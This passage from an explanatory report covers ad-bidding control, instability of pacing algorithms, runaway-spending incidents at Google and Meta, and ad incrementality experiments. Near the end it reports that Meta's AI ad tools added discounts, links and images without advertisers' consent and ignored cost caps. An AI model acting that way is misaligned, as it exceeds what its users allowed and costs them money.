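With a delay of one minute, the correction that worked perfectly without a delay makes spending swing between $6 and $14 forever. The 125% correction makes the swings grow. The 25% correction lets spending settle, but only after the campaign has overspent by about $16. The endless swings don't raise total spending, because each six-minute cycle adds up to exactly $60. An advertiser who checked the daily total would find nothing wrong, even though the campaign had bought heavily in some minutes and missed bargains in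 others.

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Bidding Agent Design in the LinkedIn Ad Marketplace*, describe a later LinkedIn system that adjusts bids instead. Throttling skips good and bad auctions alike, while lower bids mainly skip the expensive ones. In a second-price auction the agent bids v/λ for a slot it values at v, and at regular intervals it updates λ:

new λ = old λ − step × (1 − R).

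Here R is spending per auction opportunity divided by the budget per opportunity. As in Balseiro and Gur's rule, overspending raises λ, which lowers the next bids.

The agent's step size and update interval both need careful tuning. Campaigns differ greatly in scale, so LinkedIn multiplies the step by a constant chosen for each advertiser. Gao and colleagues found that too large a constant tends to make λ oscillate, because it magnifies random noise in R, while too small a constant makes the agent slow to adjust. The update interval also affects noise. If a campaign normally pays for one click every five minutes, a five-minute interval will often contain either no clicks or two clicks, and R will jump between 0 and 2 even though the market hasn't changed. Longer intervals smooth out the noise but make the agent rely on older information.

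In a live experiment, the agent raised advertisers' return on investment by 8.25% compared with LinkedIn's previous feedback controller, while LinkedIn's revenue stayed about the same. The experiment measured returns, so we can't tell from it whether the new agent overshoots or swings less. Much pacing software still depends on rules of thumb, according to *Pacing with ROI*, which describes new algorithms tested at eBay.

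A bidder with both a budget and a return target needs two corrections, which can interfere with each other. Aggarwal and colleagues cite research showing that two controllers working in sequence without coordination can perform poorly and break the advertiser's limits. A small amount of coordination did about as well as a fully joint calculation.

### Overture's sawtooth

Bidders can also destabilise each other. Overture, a search advertising company, sold positions on its results pages in first-price auctions and let advertisers change their bids at any time. *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) gives an example in which a click is worth 60 cents to one advertiser and 80 cents to another. The two outbid each other a cent at a time until the second advertiser bids 61 cents. The first advertiser won't pay that much, so it settles for second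 position and cuts its bid to the 5-cent minimum. The second advertiser then needs to bid only 6 cents to stay on top, and the two start outbidding each other again.

Overture offered software that adjusted bids automatically. The advertiser entered the most it would pay for a click, and the program raised the bid in one-cent steps to reach the best position available within that limit. It also lowered the bid whenever the advertiser could keep the same position for less. When two advertisers used such programs, their bids formed a sawtooth, with slow climbs and sudden drops. Edelman and Ostrovsky had all the bids from 1,000 of Overture's top markets between June 2002 and June 2003 and found this pattern for most keywords, most of the time.

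Each program did what its owner had asked, but the advertiser who valued the top position most held it only half the time, or less if there were more than two competitors. Overture probably lost revenue too, at least on popular keywords. Edelman and Ostrovsky estimate that an auction designed to reward truthful bidding would have raised revenue by more than 7% on keywords with at least ten bidders. Across all keywords, the same method gives about a third less revenue than Overture earned. They consider the popular keywords a better guide because markets were becoming more crowded. They also regard their estimates as lower bounds because they inferred each advertiser's value from its highest bid of the week.

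By 2005 both Google and Yahoo had moved to rules based on second-price auctions. Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top ad for ten search phrases about every seven minutes for 12 days. On both sites, the median ad held the top position for just 14 minutes. On Yahoo, two websites competing for the search phrase "mesothelioma" swapped places 14 times in less than three hours. This evidence is weaker because it includes rankings but not bids. Some of the changes may have occurred because budget-pacing software moved campaigns in and out of auctions.

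### Cycles and chaos in models

In a second-price auction, a winner cannot save money by lowering its bid, which removes the cause of Overture's cycles. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) shows that automated bidders can still cycle, even with perfect forecasts and no late data. In its model, the same auctions repeat forever and bids change continuously. Bidders have return targets but no budgets, and each one raises its pacing multiplier while its return is above target and lowers it while its return is below.

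With two bidders, the multipliers always settle if they stay within bounds and each auction is a tiny part of the total, but with three they may not. Suppose A, B and C each usually win one slot and come second for another, so that A sets B's price, B sets C's and C sets A's. If A bids more, B's costs rise and its return falls below target, so B bids less. C's slot then becomes cheaper, so C bids more. That raises A's costs, so A bids less, and the chain repeats with each change reversed.

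In simulations, rings of three and five bidders kept cycling, while a ring of four settled with every other bidder high and the rest low. Nine bidders in three linked rings followed a pattern that never exactly repeated. Bidders still meet their return targets on average over a long enough time, as long as the multipliers stay within bounds.

Under first-price rules, the bidders in this model always settle, which is surprising because Overture's programs did not. The model's bidders settle because they scale all their bids by one multiplier and never look for savings on individual bids, whereas Overture's programs lowered a bid whenever they could keep the same position for less. Paes Leme and colleagues note that using one multiplier may not be the best strategy in a first-price auction.

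*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* extends the model to behaviour that is unpredictable in the long run. Its simplest example has two bidders and two slots. Each slot is worth 2 to one bidder and 1 to the other, both bidders start with the same multiplier m, and they update it in steps:

new m = m × e^(η(2 − m)).

The multiplier m stops changing if it reaches 2, and η is the step size. Starting from 1 with η at 0.9, m goes to 2.46, 1.63, 2.28 and 1.78, approaching 2. With η at about 1.1, m alternates between 1 and 3 forever. With η at 1.5, m goes to 4.48, 0.11, 1.85, 2.32, 1.44 and 3.34, and never settles into a visible pattern. The paper proves that this example is chaotic once η reaches about 1.61. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference in the starting point can grow until the two paths bear no relation to each other.

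This is also overcorrection, though here the information is up to date, and smaller steps fix it. Keeping the multiplier from falling below 1 also removes the chaos, but with large steps the two-step swing remains. In this example, chaos left average value and revenue the same as in the stable case, but in another, with a single bidder and minimum prices, it reduced both well below their stable levels.

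The paper's other main result, which does not depend on step size, is a proof that bidders who adjust continuously can imitate a broad class of physical systems as closely as one likes. These systems include Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for its chaotic behaviour. In the simulated market, a small difference between two starting points doubles about every five units of the model's time. The imitation is proved, but the evidence that it is itself chaotic is numerical. The market's values and minimum prices were chosen to produce this behaviour, so the result does not show how common such markets are.

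Neither paper looks for cycles or chaos in a live ad market. Outsiders would struggle to do so because the platforms hold the bid records.

### Good averages without stable bids

Unstable bids need not make a market very inefficient. Gaitonde, Li and colleagues study bidders that pace their budgets with a rule like the one Balseiro and Gur published (*Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions*, 2022). They prove that the market achieves at least half of the best possible "liquid welfare", which is the most that advertisers together would be willing and able to pay for what they received. This holds whether or not the bids settle. The proof covers several auction types, including first-price and second-price, and assumes that advertisers' values come from the same distribution in every round.

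Half of the best possible result is a weak guarantee, but no better one is possible in general, even for a market that has settled. It also applies to the market as a whole, so one advertiser could still do badly. Gaitonde and colleagues give a separate guarantee for individual bidders. If rival bids also come from a fixed distribution, a bidder's average loss per auction, compared with the best fixed multiplier, shrinks towards zero. In simulations based on data from Microsoft's Bing, the loss shrank even when all the bidders were learning at once. Another learning method, Adam, did better for individual bidders but produced lower liquid welfare.

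Pacing systems do settle in some markets. *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets* (2026) recounts that Borgs and colleagues proved in 2007 that a simple budget-adjustment process converges in first-price auctions. Balseiro and Gur proved convergence in second-price auctions in 2019, under a strong condition on how spending responds to bidders' multipliers. The 2026 paper derives other sufficient conditions from that same relationship between spending and multipliers. However, no fast method can be sure of reaching a stable point in every second-price market unless a class of apparently hard problems, known as PPAD, turns out to be easy.

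*Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* (2026) proves that budget adjustments settle if the market's response to bids meets a strong condition. Under a weaker condition, it proves only that the errors become small when averaged over time. In its simulations, the average errors were small by round 30,000. A bidder that updated once a minute would take about three weeks to reach that round, and many campaigns end sooner.

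## Runaway spending at Google in 2018 and Meta in 2023 and 2024

Late data and overcorrection made DoorDash's large campaigns overspend by up to a quarter. Losses can be far larger when a control fails completely. In December 2018, a trainee in a Google exercise spent at least $1.6 million on a blank yellow ad in 45 minutes. An advertiser that normally spent $2,000 to $3,000 on Meta's ads on a Sunday lost $60,000 before 9 a.m. on 23 April 2023, and Meta's bidding system malfunctioned again on Valentine's Day 2024. The size of each buyer's loss depended more on what finally stopped the spending than on the original fault.

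### The blank yellow ad

On the evening of 4 December 2018, a plain yellow rectangle filled ad slots on websites and apps in the United States and Australia. The Irish Times' *Google mistakenly floods internet with dummy ads*, which reprints a Financial Times report, explains that Google was showing a group of trainees how to buy ads. One of them went further than planned and submitted a live order offering more than $25 per thousand impressions for space that normally sold for $2 to $4.

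The ad went out through Google's own exchange and several others, at a price that outbid most other buyers. Mediavine, a company that manages ads for publishers, saw hourly spending rise by 840%, according to AdExchanger's *Multimillion-Dollar Oops! Google Will Pay Publishers*. Some publishers and exchanges each took in more than $100,000. Publishers noticed something was wrong and wondered whether the ad was malware, but nobody at Google noticed for 45 minutes. Google said it acted "as soon as we were made aware", which suggests that the warning came from outside the training group.

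Google would not say how much the order cost. The lower estimate, $1.6 million, is the sum of the figures AdExchanger could confirm, so it is a minimum. The higher estimate, $10 million or more, comes from industry sources who based it on the number of publishers they knew had shown the ad. The two estimates correspond to spending of about $36,000 and $222,000 a minute, and to 64 million and 400 million showings at $25 per thousand.

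BBC's *Google trainee puts up dummy advert by mistake* reports that Google promised new controls. A practice system with no connection to live auctions would have made the trainee's mistake harmless. A price check could also have caught it, since the bid was at least six times the usual price. If the account had a spending limit, it was high enough to allow $1.6 million of spending in less than an hour.

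Repayment was straightforward because Google admitted its mistake and could easily afford to pay. The order had used an account on DV360, Google's demand-side platform, and publishers traced the account to The Iconic, an Australian fashion retailer. Google said the retailer was not to blame and agreed to pay the publishers, who had expected a dispute. Meta's advertisers had a harder time in 2023 because they had already paid the company that made the mistake.

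### Daily budgets far above normal spending

Many online shops that advertise with Meta set a very high daily budget and a tight cost cap, which limits the average price of a conversion. AdExchanger's *This Is What Caused Meta's Overspending Glitch* reports that the daily budget could be 10 to 20 times what an account would plan to spend even on a busy day.

This makes sense as long as the cost cap works. AdExchanger gives the example of a hypothetical bedding company whose pillowcases the actor Matthew McConaughey praises in a TV interview. The company will pay at most $20.80 in advertising per sale and usually spends $2,500 a day, which buys at least 120 sales. After the interview, 20 times as many people are ready to buy. The company would be willing to spend $50,000 that day, because the money would bring in at least 2,400 sales. With a daily budget of $3,000, its ads would stop before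 it could make most of those sales.

On an ordinary day, the software can find only a limited number of buyers at $20.80 each, so spending stays low whatever the budget. Advertisers could therefore set a daily budget to suit the best possible day. One agency head described this budget as an amount that they would "be uncomfortable paying" even while the ads were making money.

### The morning of 23 April 2023

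Meta's status page, which Value Added Resource's *Facebook Ads Glitch Sends Brands Into Panic* (2023) reproduces, listed the start of the trouble as 1 a.m. Pacific time (4 a.m. Eastern). Advertisers put the start earlier, and AdExchanger's *More Than A Bug?* reports that the overspending ran from roughly 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. Eastern, when most customers were asleep. Alex Gorlick, who runs a marketing agency, found that one client's account had used 90% of its daily budget by 9 a.m. He then found the same problem across all his clients, with each new customer costing them about three times as much as usual (CNBC's *Meta just suffered a major Facebook ad glitch* (2023)).

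Meta temporarily stopped showing ads on its Audience Network, which places ads in other companies' apps and sites. According to MediaPost's *System Glitch Causes Significant Facebook Advertising Overspend*, Meta marked the problem as resolved at 7:40 p.m. Eastern time. That was almost 16 hours after the start time on its status page. By then many advertisers had paused their campaigns themselves. Some large brands that kept advertising did well later in the day because so many competitors had left.

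Higher prices accounted for most of the extra spending. AdExchanger's *Meta Has Lost The Pulse Of Its Customer Base* says that Meta charged far more for the ads it showed, rather than showing 100 times as many as usual. Ad buyers told MediaPost that CPMs had risen by 200% to 500% since the day before.

Meta gave only brief explanations. It told a group of advertisers that the cause was "a problem with an automated system", according to Search Engine Land's *A catastrophic Meta bug caused overspending, higher-than-average CPA’s*. Its sales representatives linked the fault, at least in part, to web-to-app optimisation, an optional feature that Meta had been urging advertisers to switch on. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the fault had caused "some miscalibration" in campaigns with certain sales goals (*Facebook’s Ad System Went Nuts and Ripped Off Customers*).

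If Meta meant that its predicted probabilities of a sale were wrong, that would explain how a cost cap could fail while still switched on, since the cap relies on those predictions. Suppose one in 1,000 showings of the bedding company's ads leads to a sale, so that its $20.80 cap allows a CPM of $20.80. If the model starts predicting one sale in 100 showings, the bidder will pay a CPM of up to $208, and it may spend the whole budget before the data show the shortfall in sales.

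A fault does more damage when it affects many bidders at once. In a second-price auction, a lone bidder that overvalues a slot pays only what the runner-up bid. If the runner-up uses the same faulty software, its bid will also be too high, and so will the price. This fits the account of Yarden Shaked, head of the analytics firm Varos, who told CNBC that there had been a "bidding war for nothing", as if shoppers had suddenly started fighting over an old toaster.

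It isn't clear how many cost caps failed. Proxima, an ad technology firm with data on 108 companies, said companies with cost caps were unaffected. AdExchanger's sources said the caps had stopped working. Both could be right about the accounts they saw, especially if the fault mainly affected advertisers who had switched on the optional feature. But a working cap could hardly have allowed the $60,000 loss, since the advertiser saw almost no sales or site traffic that morning.

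Estimates of the total damage are rough. Varos, which had data on more than 3,000 companies, found that CPMs had at least doubled for about 36% of them and risen significantly for another third. Silicon Republic reports that Triple Whale, another analytics firm, found that roughly 2,300 American shops spent 147% more than on a typical Sunday. Triple Whale also put total spending for the day at about $3.7 million. If both figures cover the same shops, those shops spent about $2.2 million more than usual, or around $950 each.

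AdExchanger thought the losses came to tens of millions of dollars and perhaps hundreds of millions. If each affected advertiser lost $950, a total loss of $100 million would require about 105,000 of them, or 3.5% of the roughly 3 million businesses thought to advertise with Meta. That is possible, but nobody outside Meta could count the affected advertisers. Barry Hott, a marketing consultant, called the day "very painful" but suspected that the overall effect might be fairly small, because Meta had had large faults before. He recalled one on the day before Black Friday in 2020.

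### Inside the budget and far outside the plan

Meta's rules let it spend up to 25% more than an advertiser's daily budget. Early complaints described campaigns that had spent two or even four times their budgets, but Meta told Gizmodo it had no evidence that any had exceeded its budget by more than 25%. The two ad accounts that AdExchanger described in most detail support Meta's claim. One belonged to a brand that bought its ads through an agency, and the other, which appears in AdExchanger's *How Meta Has (Or Hasn’t) Responded To A Major Account Overspend Error*, belonged to a woman who sells homemade clothing online.

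| | Brand with an agency | Homemade clothing seller |
|---|---|---|
| Normal Sunday spending | $2,000 to $3,000 | $50 to $150 |
| Daily budget | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Daily budget as a multiple of normal | 17 to 25 | 67 to 200 |
| Most Meta could spend, at 125% | $62,500 | $12,500 |
| Spent on 23 April | $60,000 | $12,500 |
| Spending as a multiple of normal | 20 to 30 | 83 to 250 |

The brand's marketer learned of the loss at 9 a.m. from messages on his phone. He said the brand would have looked into it if Monday's report had shown $5,000 of spending. If the account had spent the $60,000 at a steady rate between 2 a.m. and 9 a.m., it would have passed $5,000 in about 35 minutes. A daily report was much too slow for a system that could spend a month's money in a few hours.

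The clothing seller rarely spent $1,000 in a day. She had profitably spent more than $5,000 on a few occasions after an influencer mentioned her clothes, and she set a $10,000 budget in case an even better day came. She had also followed Meta's suggestion to switch on the web-to-app feature. Her account spent $12,500, exactly the maximum of 125% of her budget. She said the visitors she got for it would have been a below-average return on $100.

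Meta's representatives repeatedly told advertisers that spending had stayed within 125% of the daily budget. That was probably true, but it addressed only half of the complaint. The advertisers had also limited how much they would pay for each sale, and staying within the budget did not excuse breaking that limit. One marketing chief, whose company had spent $50 million on Meta ads the year before, pointed out that even reaching the daily budget left his department in trouble, because the money had brought in nothing.

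### Refunds and proof of loss

On the day of the fault, Meta said only that a technical issue had affected some advertisers and that it had fixed the problem. On 2 May it added that "some ad accounts will be getting compensation". It did not notify the affected accounts, so advertisers who had missed the story on Twitter could log in the next week and find no sign that anything had gone wrong. AdExchanger contrasted this with the emails and on-screen messages that Meta had sent to promote the web-to-app feature.

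Meta left advertisers to find and prove their own losses. They had to identify the affected campaigns and supply several weeks of records of normal spending and returns to show that the disputed money had produced nothing. Large advertisers had staff and agencies for this, and some could reach a human representative. The clothing seller submitted little more than the total she had lost, and Meta rejected her request within a few days. She used a line of credit to cover the shortfall while she kept trying.

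This arrangement put the burden of proof on advertisers, who had less information than Meta. Meta reported on its status page that the fault had not affected its reporting and that the accounts showed actual spending. It therefore had records of what it had charged every advertiser and what it normally charged them, and could presumably have found most of the unusual losses without waiting for complaints.

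Six agency executives told AdExchanger that advertisers should expect refunds of between half and two thirds of the day's spending, probably as credits for more Meta ads. Some payments began on 12 May. Aisha Counts and Alex Barinka of Bloomberg, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Yet Another Bug in Facebook Ads*, found that the amounts were inconsistent. Agencies told them that big spenders and people with contacts at Meta had had better luck with refunds in the past. Meta does not tell advertisers how it calculates the amount, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch*. Meta eventually apologised for "any inconvenience".

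A platform that gives only partial refunds keeps some of the money from its own mistake, and delayed refunds make things worse for small firms. AdExchanger compared the losses to an interest-free loan to Meta. Businesses can't pay rent or suppliers with ad credits, and several small businesses needed cash because they had expected ads on that scale to bring in sales immediately.

Google has handled similar faults quite differently. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Issued Credits For Shopping Ads CPC Bug* shows that after a bug in Google's automated bidder raised spending on Shopping ads, the company fixed the problem within hours and credited the affected accounts itself. In January 2024, however, a large online retailer's Google spending jumped by 76% in a day. Swipe Insight's *eComm Client Receives £178,230 Refund from Google After Bidding System Issue* (2024) reports that Google's support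 staff called this normal, said it was within the budget limits and closed the case.

The retailer had just lowered its target return by 15%, so some increase in spending was expected. But spending had also risen by 111% in some campaigns that nobody had changed. Resolving the matter took four months and more than 30 emails, and an advertiser with less at stake would probably have given up. Google eventually acknowledged a fault in its bidding system and paid £178,230 as a "goodwill gesture".

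### Valentine's Day 2024 and later faults

RC Williams, co-founder of a marketing agency in Philadelphia, was using Meta's Advantage+ shopping campaigns for two clients on 14 February 2024. Within a couple of hours, the software had spent about 75% of both clients' daily budgets. The Verge's *Meta’s ‘set it and forget it’ AI ad tools are misfiring* (2024) reports that the cost per thousand impressions was about $250, compared with the usual less than $28, and that the ads earned almost nothing.

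Meta acknowledged a bug and apologised but did not tell Williams what had happened. It refunded his agency almost a month later, after several requests. He said that Advantage+ had ignored cost caps many times since then. In early April his agency went back to setting up campaigns by hand, which took an extra 10 to 20 minutes per set of ads.

Search Engine Land's *Meta apologizes after ad error causes campaigns to overspend by ‘thousands’* probably describes the same fault. It reports that campaigns overspent their budgets and seemed to ignore their cost caps, and that refunds would take four to eight weeks. One advertiser reported receiving about $80 in credit after losing $6,000, though the claim was still open.

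The later complaints are harder to assess. Marketers described weeks of erratic results, while Meta said its system was working as expected for "the vast majority of advertisers" and that it had fixed a few technical issues. Ads can also do badly because of stronger competition or a poor offer. The evidence for the Valentine's Day bug is much better, since Meta admitted it and Williams had figures for two clients.

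In November 2025, advertisers told AdExchanger anonymously that Meta was again spending entire daily budgets, and sometimes 150% of them, in the first hour of the day. According to AdExchanger's *Meta’s Ad Platform Is Going Haywire In Time For The Holidays (Again)* (2025), refunds had become nearly impossible for many advertisers to get because Meta had shown real ads to real people, even if at one in the morning. Large brands that lost six- or seven-figure sums could still get ad credits. Meta said that it had fixed a few bugs and saw no further worrying trends.

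Some of the newer faults cost advertisers money outside the ad budget. Two advertisers in the same report said Meta had switched on, without their asking, a feature that adds price promotions to ads. Another marketer said the feature had advertised a 100% discount because his client's account contained codes for sending free gifts. A year later, *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Meta's tools had posted discount offers even when advertisers had turned promotions off. A daily budget does not limit this kind of loss, because the advertiser loses the money on the sale.

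Meta has also moved more of the risk to its customers. From 30 October 2026, its terms make advertisers solely responsible for changes that its AI makes to their ads, according to *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026). Agencies told Rijo that Meta had added links, translations and AI images to ads without their consent.

### The working control and its backstop

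For Meta's advertisers in 2023, the cost cap normally limited spending, and the daily budget was a backstop in case the cap failed. When the cap failed, spending grew until it reached the budget or somebody paused the campaign. A budget of 20 times normal spending therefore allowed a loss of that size, and Meta's 25% tolerance for exceeding the budget raised it to 25 times normal spending.

In both of the cases AdExchanger detailed, the backstop kept spending within 125% of the account's daily budget, even on what many advertisers called the worst day in the platform's history. This limit, which depended only on counting money, held even though the one that depended on predicting sales failed. But the budgets were too high for the backstop to be of much use.

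With a daily budget of $1,000, the clothing seller could have lost at most $1,250 on 23 April, but she would also have lost sales on the few days when spending more than $5,000 was profitable. Whether the lower budget would have been better depends on how often such days come and how quickly she could raise it when one did. A seller who notices a rush of orders can raise a budget in a minute or two, but getting $12,500 back from Meta could take weeks, if it happened at all. The lower budget looks like the better choice for a small business that could not easily survive the larger loss.

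An alert or automatic pause is a compromise. Suppose the brand with the $50,000 budget had set its ads to pause when spending passed $5,000, until a person approved more. At the steady rate assumed earlier, a pause that came half an hour late would have stopped spending at about $9,300. On a day with a real surge in sales, the brand would have lost sales only until someone answered the alert. Triple Whale, which sells automatic rules of this kind, recommended them on the day of the fault.

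A cost cap is a poor substitute for a firm budget, because a bidder that counts worthless conversions can stay within the cap while wasting every dollar. AdExchanger argued that a failure of the daily budgets would hardly have mattered if the cost caps had held, since every extra dollar would have brought in sales at an acceptable price. That was true of the sellers it interviewed, as long as their recorded sales were real and they had enough stock to fill the orders.

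Platforms can also loosen their limits on overspending. In 2023, Meta allowed spending of up to 25% over the daily budget. *Increased Budget Flexibility*, by the Meta ads specialist Jon Loomer, quotes a later notice that allows up to 75% over on some days, as long as the week's total doesn't exceed seven times the daily budget. With the same settings as in 2023, the clothing seller could now lose $17,500 in a day and the brand $87,500. The weekly limit helps an advertiser who plans to spend the full budget every day, but it does little for one who normally spends a twentieth of it.

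A backstop can also fail along with the system it guards. ToneDen, a company that automates Facebook campaigns, set its customers' budgets using data from Facebook. On the night of 27 March 2022, Facebook began sending minimum budgets in an inconsistent format. ToneDen's *Facebook Overspend Bug Refund Instructions* (2022) explains that this reset campaign budgets at inflated levels, and the campaigns quickly spent the money meant for their whole run. ToneDen's software then paused the campaigns when they reached the next limit, their total budget.

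Outside tools that monitor spending have the same weakness if their figures come from the platform. Shape, a budgeting tool that can pause Google campaigns automatically, had this problem between 22 June and 3 July, probably in 2026. Google had tightened a limit on large data requests and began rejecting some of Shape's. According to NinjaCat's *Incident*, Shape's automatic pacing and pausing then relied on old spending figures, so campaigns near their limits could exceed them. Shape has since added alerts for rejected requests. A more cautious tool would pause any campaign near its limit whenever the latest figures were too old, though this would sometimes stop ads that had money left to spend.

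## eBay's experiments and the problem of paying for the wrong result

A bidder can stay within its budget and cost cap while the ads it buys add almost nothing to sales, even when the software works as designed. The cap applies to recorded conversions, and the platform records a conversion whenever a sale fits its attribution rule, which determines which ad gets credit for a sale. Meta's current default, according to TheOptimizer's *How Meta Ads Attribution Actually Works in 2026*, includes purchases made within seven days of clicking an ad or one day of seeing it. Such a rule counts a sale even if the customer would have bought anyway. Most advertisers never measure incrementality, the share of conversions that would not have happened without the ad.

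### Two audiences

Suppose a bicycle shop makes $150 on each sale before advertising costs. It can spend $1,000 advertising either to people who recently looked at its bicycles or to people who have never heard of it. The advertising platform credits an ad with every purchase by someone who saw it.

| | Recent visitors | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| People who see the ads | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Sales without the ads | 48 | 15 |
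| Sales with the ads (all attributed) | 50 | 25 |
| Cost per attributed sale | $20 | $40 |
| Incremental sales | 2 | 10 |
| Cost per incremental sale | $500 | $100 |
| Profit or loss from the ads | −$700 | +$500 |

A bidder that maximises attributed sales, with a budget of $1,000 and a cap of $40 per sale, will spend the money on the recent visitors. Its report will show 50 sales at half the permitted cost, although the shop has lost $700. If the owner then lowers the cap to $30, the bidder can no longer advertise only to the strangers, even though they are the only audience worth paying for.

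The ads raise each person's chance of buying by 0.02 percentage points, among both recent visitors and strangers. Let p₁ be the chance that someone buys after seeing the ad and p₀ the chance that the same person buys without it. Showing the ad is worth p₁ − p₀ times the profit on a sale, but a bidder that aims for attributed sales values it using p₁ alone. Since p₁ is 0.5% for recent visitors and 0.05% for strangers, the bidder will pay up to ten times as much to reach a recent visitor, even though the ad has the same effect on both.

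Better predictions can make this worse, because a more accurate estimate of p₁ helps the bidder find people who have almost decided to buy, and an ad often has little effect on them.

### eBay switches off its ads

In 2012 eBay was buying search ads on more than 100 million keywords and keyword combinations, using software that updated its bids daily. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) describes what happened when the company turned some of these ads off.

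The first experiment tested ads on brand keywords, which are searches that include the word "eBay". In March 2012 the company stopped buying these ads on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine but kept them on Google for comparison. People who had been clicking the ad now clicked the ordinary link to eBay in the search results, which cost the company nothing. After adjusting for normal changes in traffic with the Google figures, the economists found that eBay kept 99.5% of the clicks. The ads had looked excellent by attribution because people who type a shop's name into a search engine often buy something there.

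Ads on other keywords, such as the name of a product, had a better chance of bringing in customers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Google lets advertisers choose where their ads appear, so eBay stopped its non-brand ads in about 30% of the 210 US media markets. It then compared sales there with sales in markets where the ads continued.

The ads raised sales by an estimated 0.66%, too little to distinguish from zero. eBay's US revenue was about $2.9 billion a year, so the increase was worth roughly $19 million, while the ads cost $51 million, a loss of 63 cents on every dollar spent. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 124% to a loss of 3%. The experiment therefore could not rule out that the ads had no effect, but it suggested, if only barely, that they did not pay for themselves.

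Without an experiment, eBay could have drawn the opposite conclusion from its own records. A simple statistical comparison of ad spending and sales implied a return of more than 4,100%. Adjusting for differences between regions and dates reduced that to about 1,600%, which was still far too high. Neither calculation separated the effect of the ads from shoppers' demand. When more people want to buy things, more of them search, so eBay's ad spending and sales rise together.

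Blake and colleagues also found that the ads influenced new and infrequent customers, a benefit that didn't show in the average. Frequent customers, who accounted for most of the cost, bought just as much without the ads.

eBay's loss of 63% is a poor guide to what another company would find, because eBay was one of the best-known shops on the internet. A small firm may appear far down the unpaid results, and a rival may buy the ad above its name. The experiments also measured sales over a fairly short period, so they could have missed customers who took longer to respond to the ads. Still, any company that judges search ads by attributed sales could make the same measurement mistake, and it would need some kind of experiment to find out how large the mistake was.

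### What randomised tests found on Facebook

Facebook lets advertisers run a holdout test, in which it withholds a campaign's ads from a random part of the audience. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) explains that the campaign still enters auctions for people in the holdout group, but when it wins, Facebook shows them the runner-up's ad. These people therefore see what they would have seen without the campaign. The difference in purchases between the two groups gives the campaign's lift, which is the extra conversions as a percentage of those that would have happened anyway.

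Most campaigns run without a holdout group, so advertisers often try to estimate the effect by comparing people who saw the ads with people who didn't. Gordon and colleagues took 663 tests from late 2019 and early 2020, set the holdout groups aside, and checked whether statistical adjustment could recover the right answer. They had more than 5,000 variables for each user, including Facebook's prediction of whether that person would convert. Their first method, propensity matching, compares users who were about equally likely to see the ad. Their second, double machine learning, also models how likely each user is to convert.

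| Recorded action | Median lift in the randomised tests | Double machine learning | Propensity matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For final steps, the better method's median estimate was almost five times too high. People who use Facebook a lot see more ads and also tend to buy more online. Facebook's software also chooses whom to show an ad partly by predicting who will convert. Correcting for that selection would require detailed records of every auction, which platforms generally do not keep. Advertisers and the firms they hire have even less data, so they probably could not do better.

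The same tests are also the best evidence against concluding from eBay that online ads don't work. Most advertisers measured several actions, giving 1,673 results in all. Of these, 1,170 were statistically significant, and all but ten of those were positive. Haus' *Meta is changing its attribution settings* reports that 640 experiments on Meta's platforms found an average lift of 19% in the result each brand cared about most, though Haus sells such experiments.

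These advertisers had all chosen to run tests, so they may not be typical. A positive lift can also be unprofitable. If 20,000 people would have bought anyway, a lift of 5% adds 1,000 sales, so a $100,000 campaign costs $100 per added sale. That would be a good result for the bicycle shop, but a shop that makes $30 a sale would lose $70 on each one.

Attribution was much less misleading on Facebook than on eBay's search ads. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, compared 2,226 randomised test results with counts of purchases and other actions within seven days of a click. On average, the click-based counts per dollar were 1.33 times the true incremental figure. The counts ranked campaigns quite well, but an advertiser who used them to decide which campaigns were worth the money would have made a different decision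 than the randomised test supported in 12% to 20% of cases. The paper warns against assuming that attribution would work as well for search ads, because people who search for a product already intend to buy something.

A sale credited to an ad view is probably less likely to have been caused by the ad than a sale credited to a click. *Incremental Attribution on Meta*, a guide by the measurement vendor WorkMagic, cites an analysis in which 37.7% of the purchases credited to ads would have happened without the ads. The analysis used a rule that credited ads with purchases made within seven days of a click or one day of a view.

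Even large tests can miss a real effect. The median test in the 2022 study covered 7.3 million people, yet a quarter of the results had less than a 50% chance of detecting a lift of 10%, which is twice the median lift for final steps. Small advertisers have a much harder time detecting an effect. If a shop with 300 sales a month withheld its ads from half its audience, the two halves would have to differ by about 34 sales, or 23%, before chance became an unlikely explanation. A shop whose ads do work also gives up sales for as long as the test runs.

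### Uber pays for its own customers

Kevin Frisch, who was head of performance marketing at Uber in 2017, described what happened there in *Historic Ad Fraud at Uber with Kevin Frisch*, a Marketing Today podcast episode. Birmingham reports in *How Uber Learned It Had A Huge Ad Fraud Problem* that Frisch said the company turned off $100 million of its $150 million in annual spending on ads for new riders and "basically saw no change" in app installs. This is one person's recollection, though Uber's court filings describe much the same thing.

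Frisch made the discovery by accident. Uber's ads kept appearing on Breitbart, a right-wing news site, after he had cancelled them there. He cut off every ad network that might be responsible, which together accounted for about 10% of the spending, and noticed that the number of new riders did not fall.

Uber paid only when a new rider completed a first trip with a real credit card. This kept networks from collecting money for fake people, but it didn't show whether an ad had caused the trip. Frisch said the networks claimed credit for real people instead. In his example, someone installs a free app that promises to save battery power. When the phone's owner later types "Uber" into the app store, the battery app secretly generates a click on an Uber ad. The attribution system finds a click just before the install, and the network collects $20 for a rider who was already looking for Uber.

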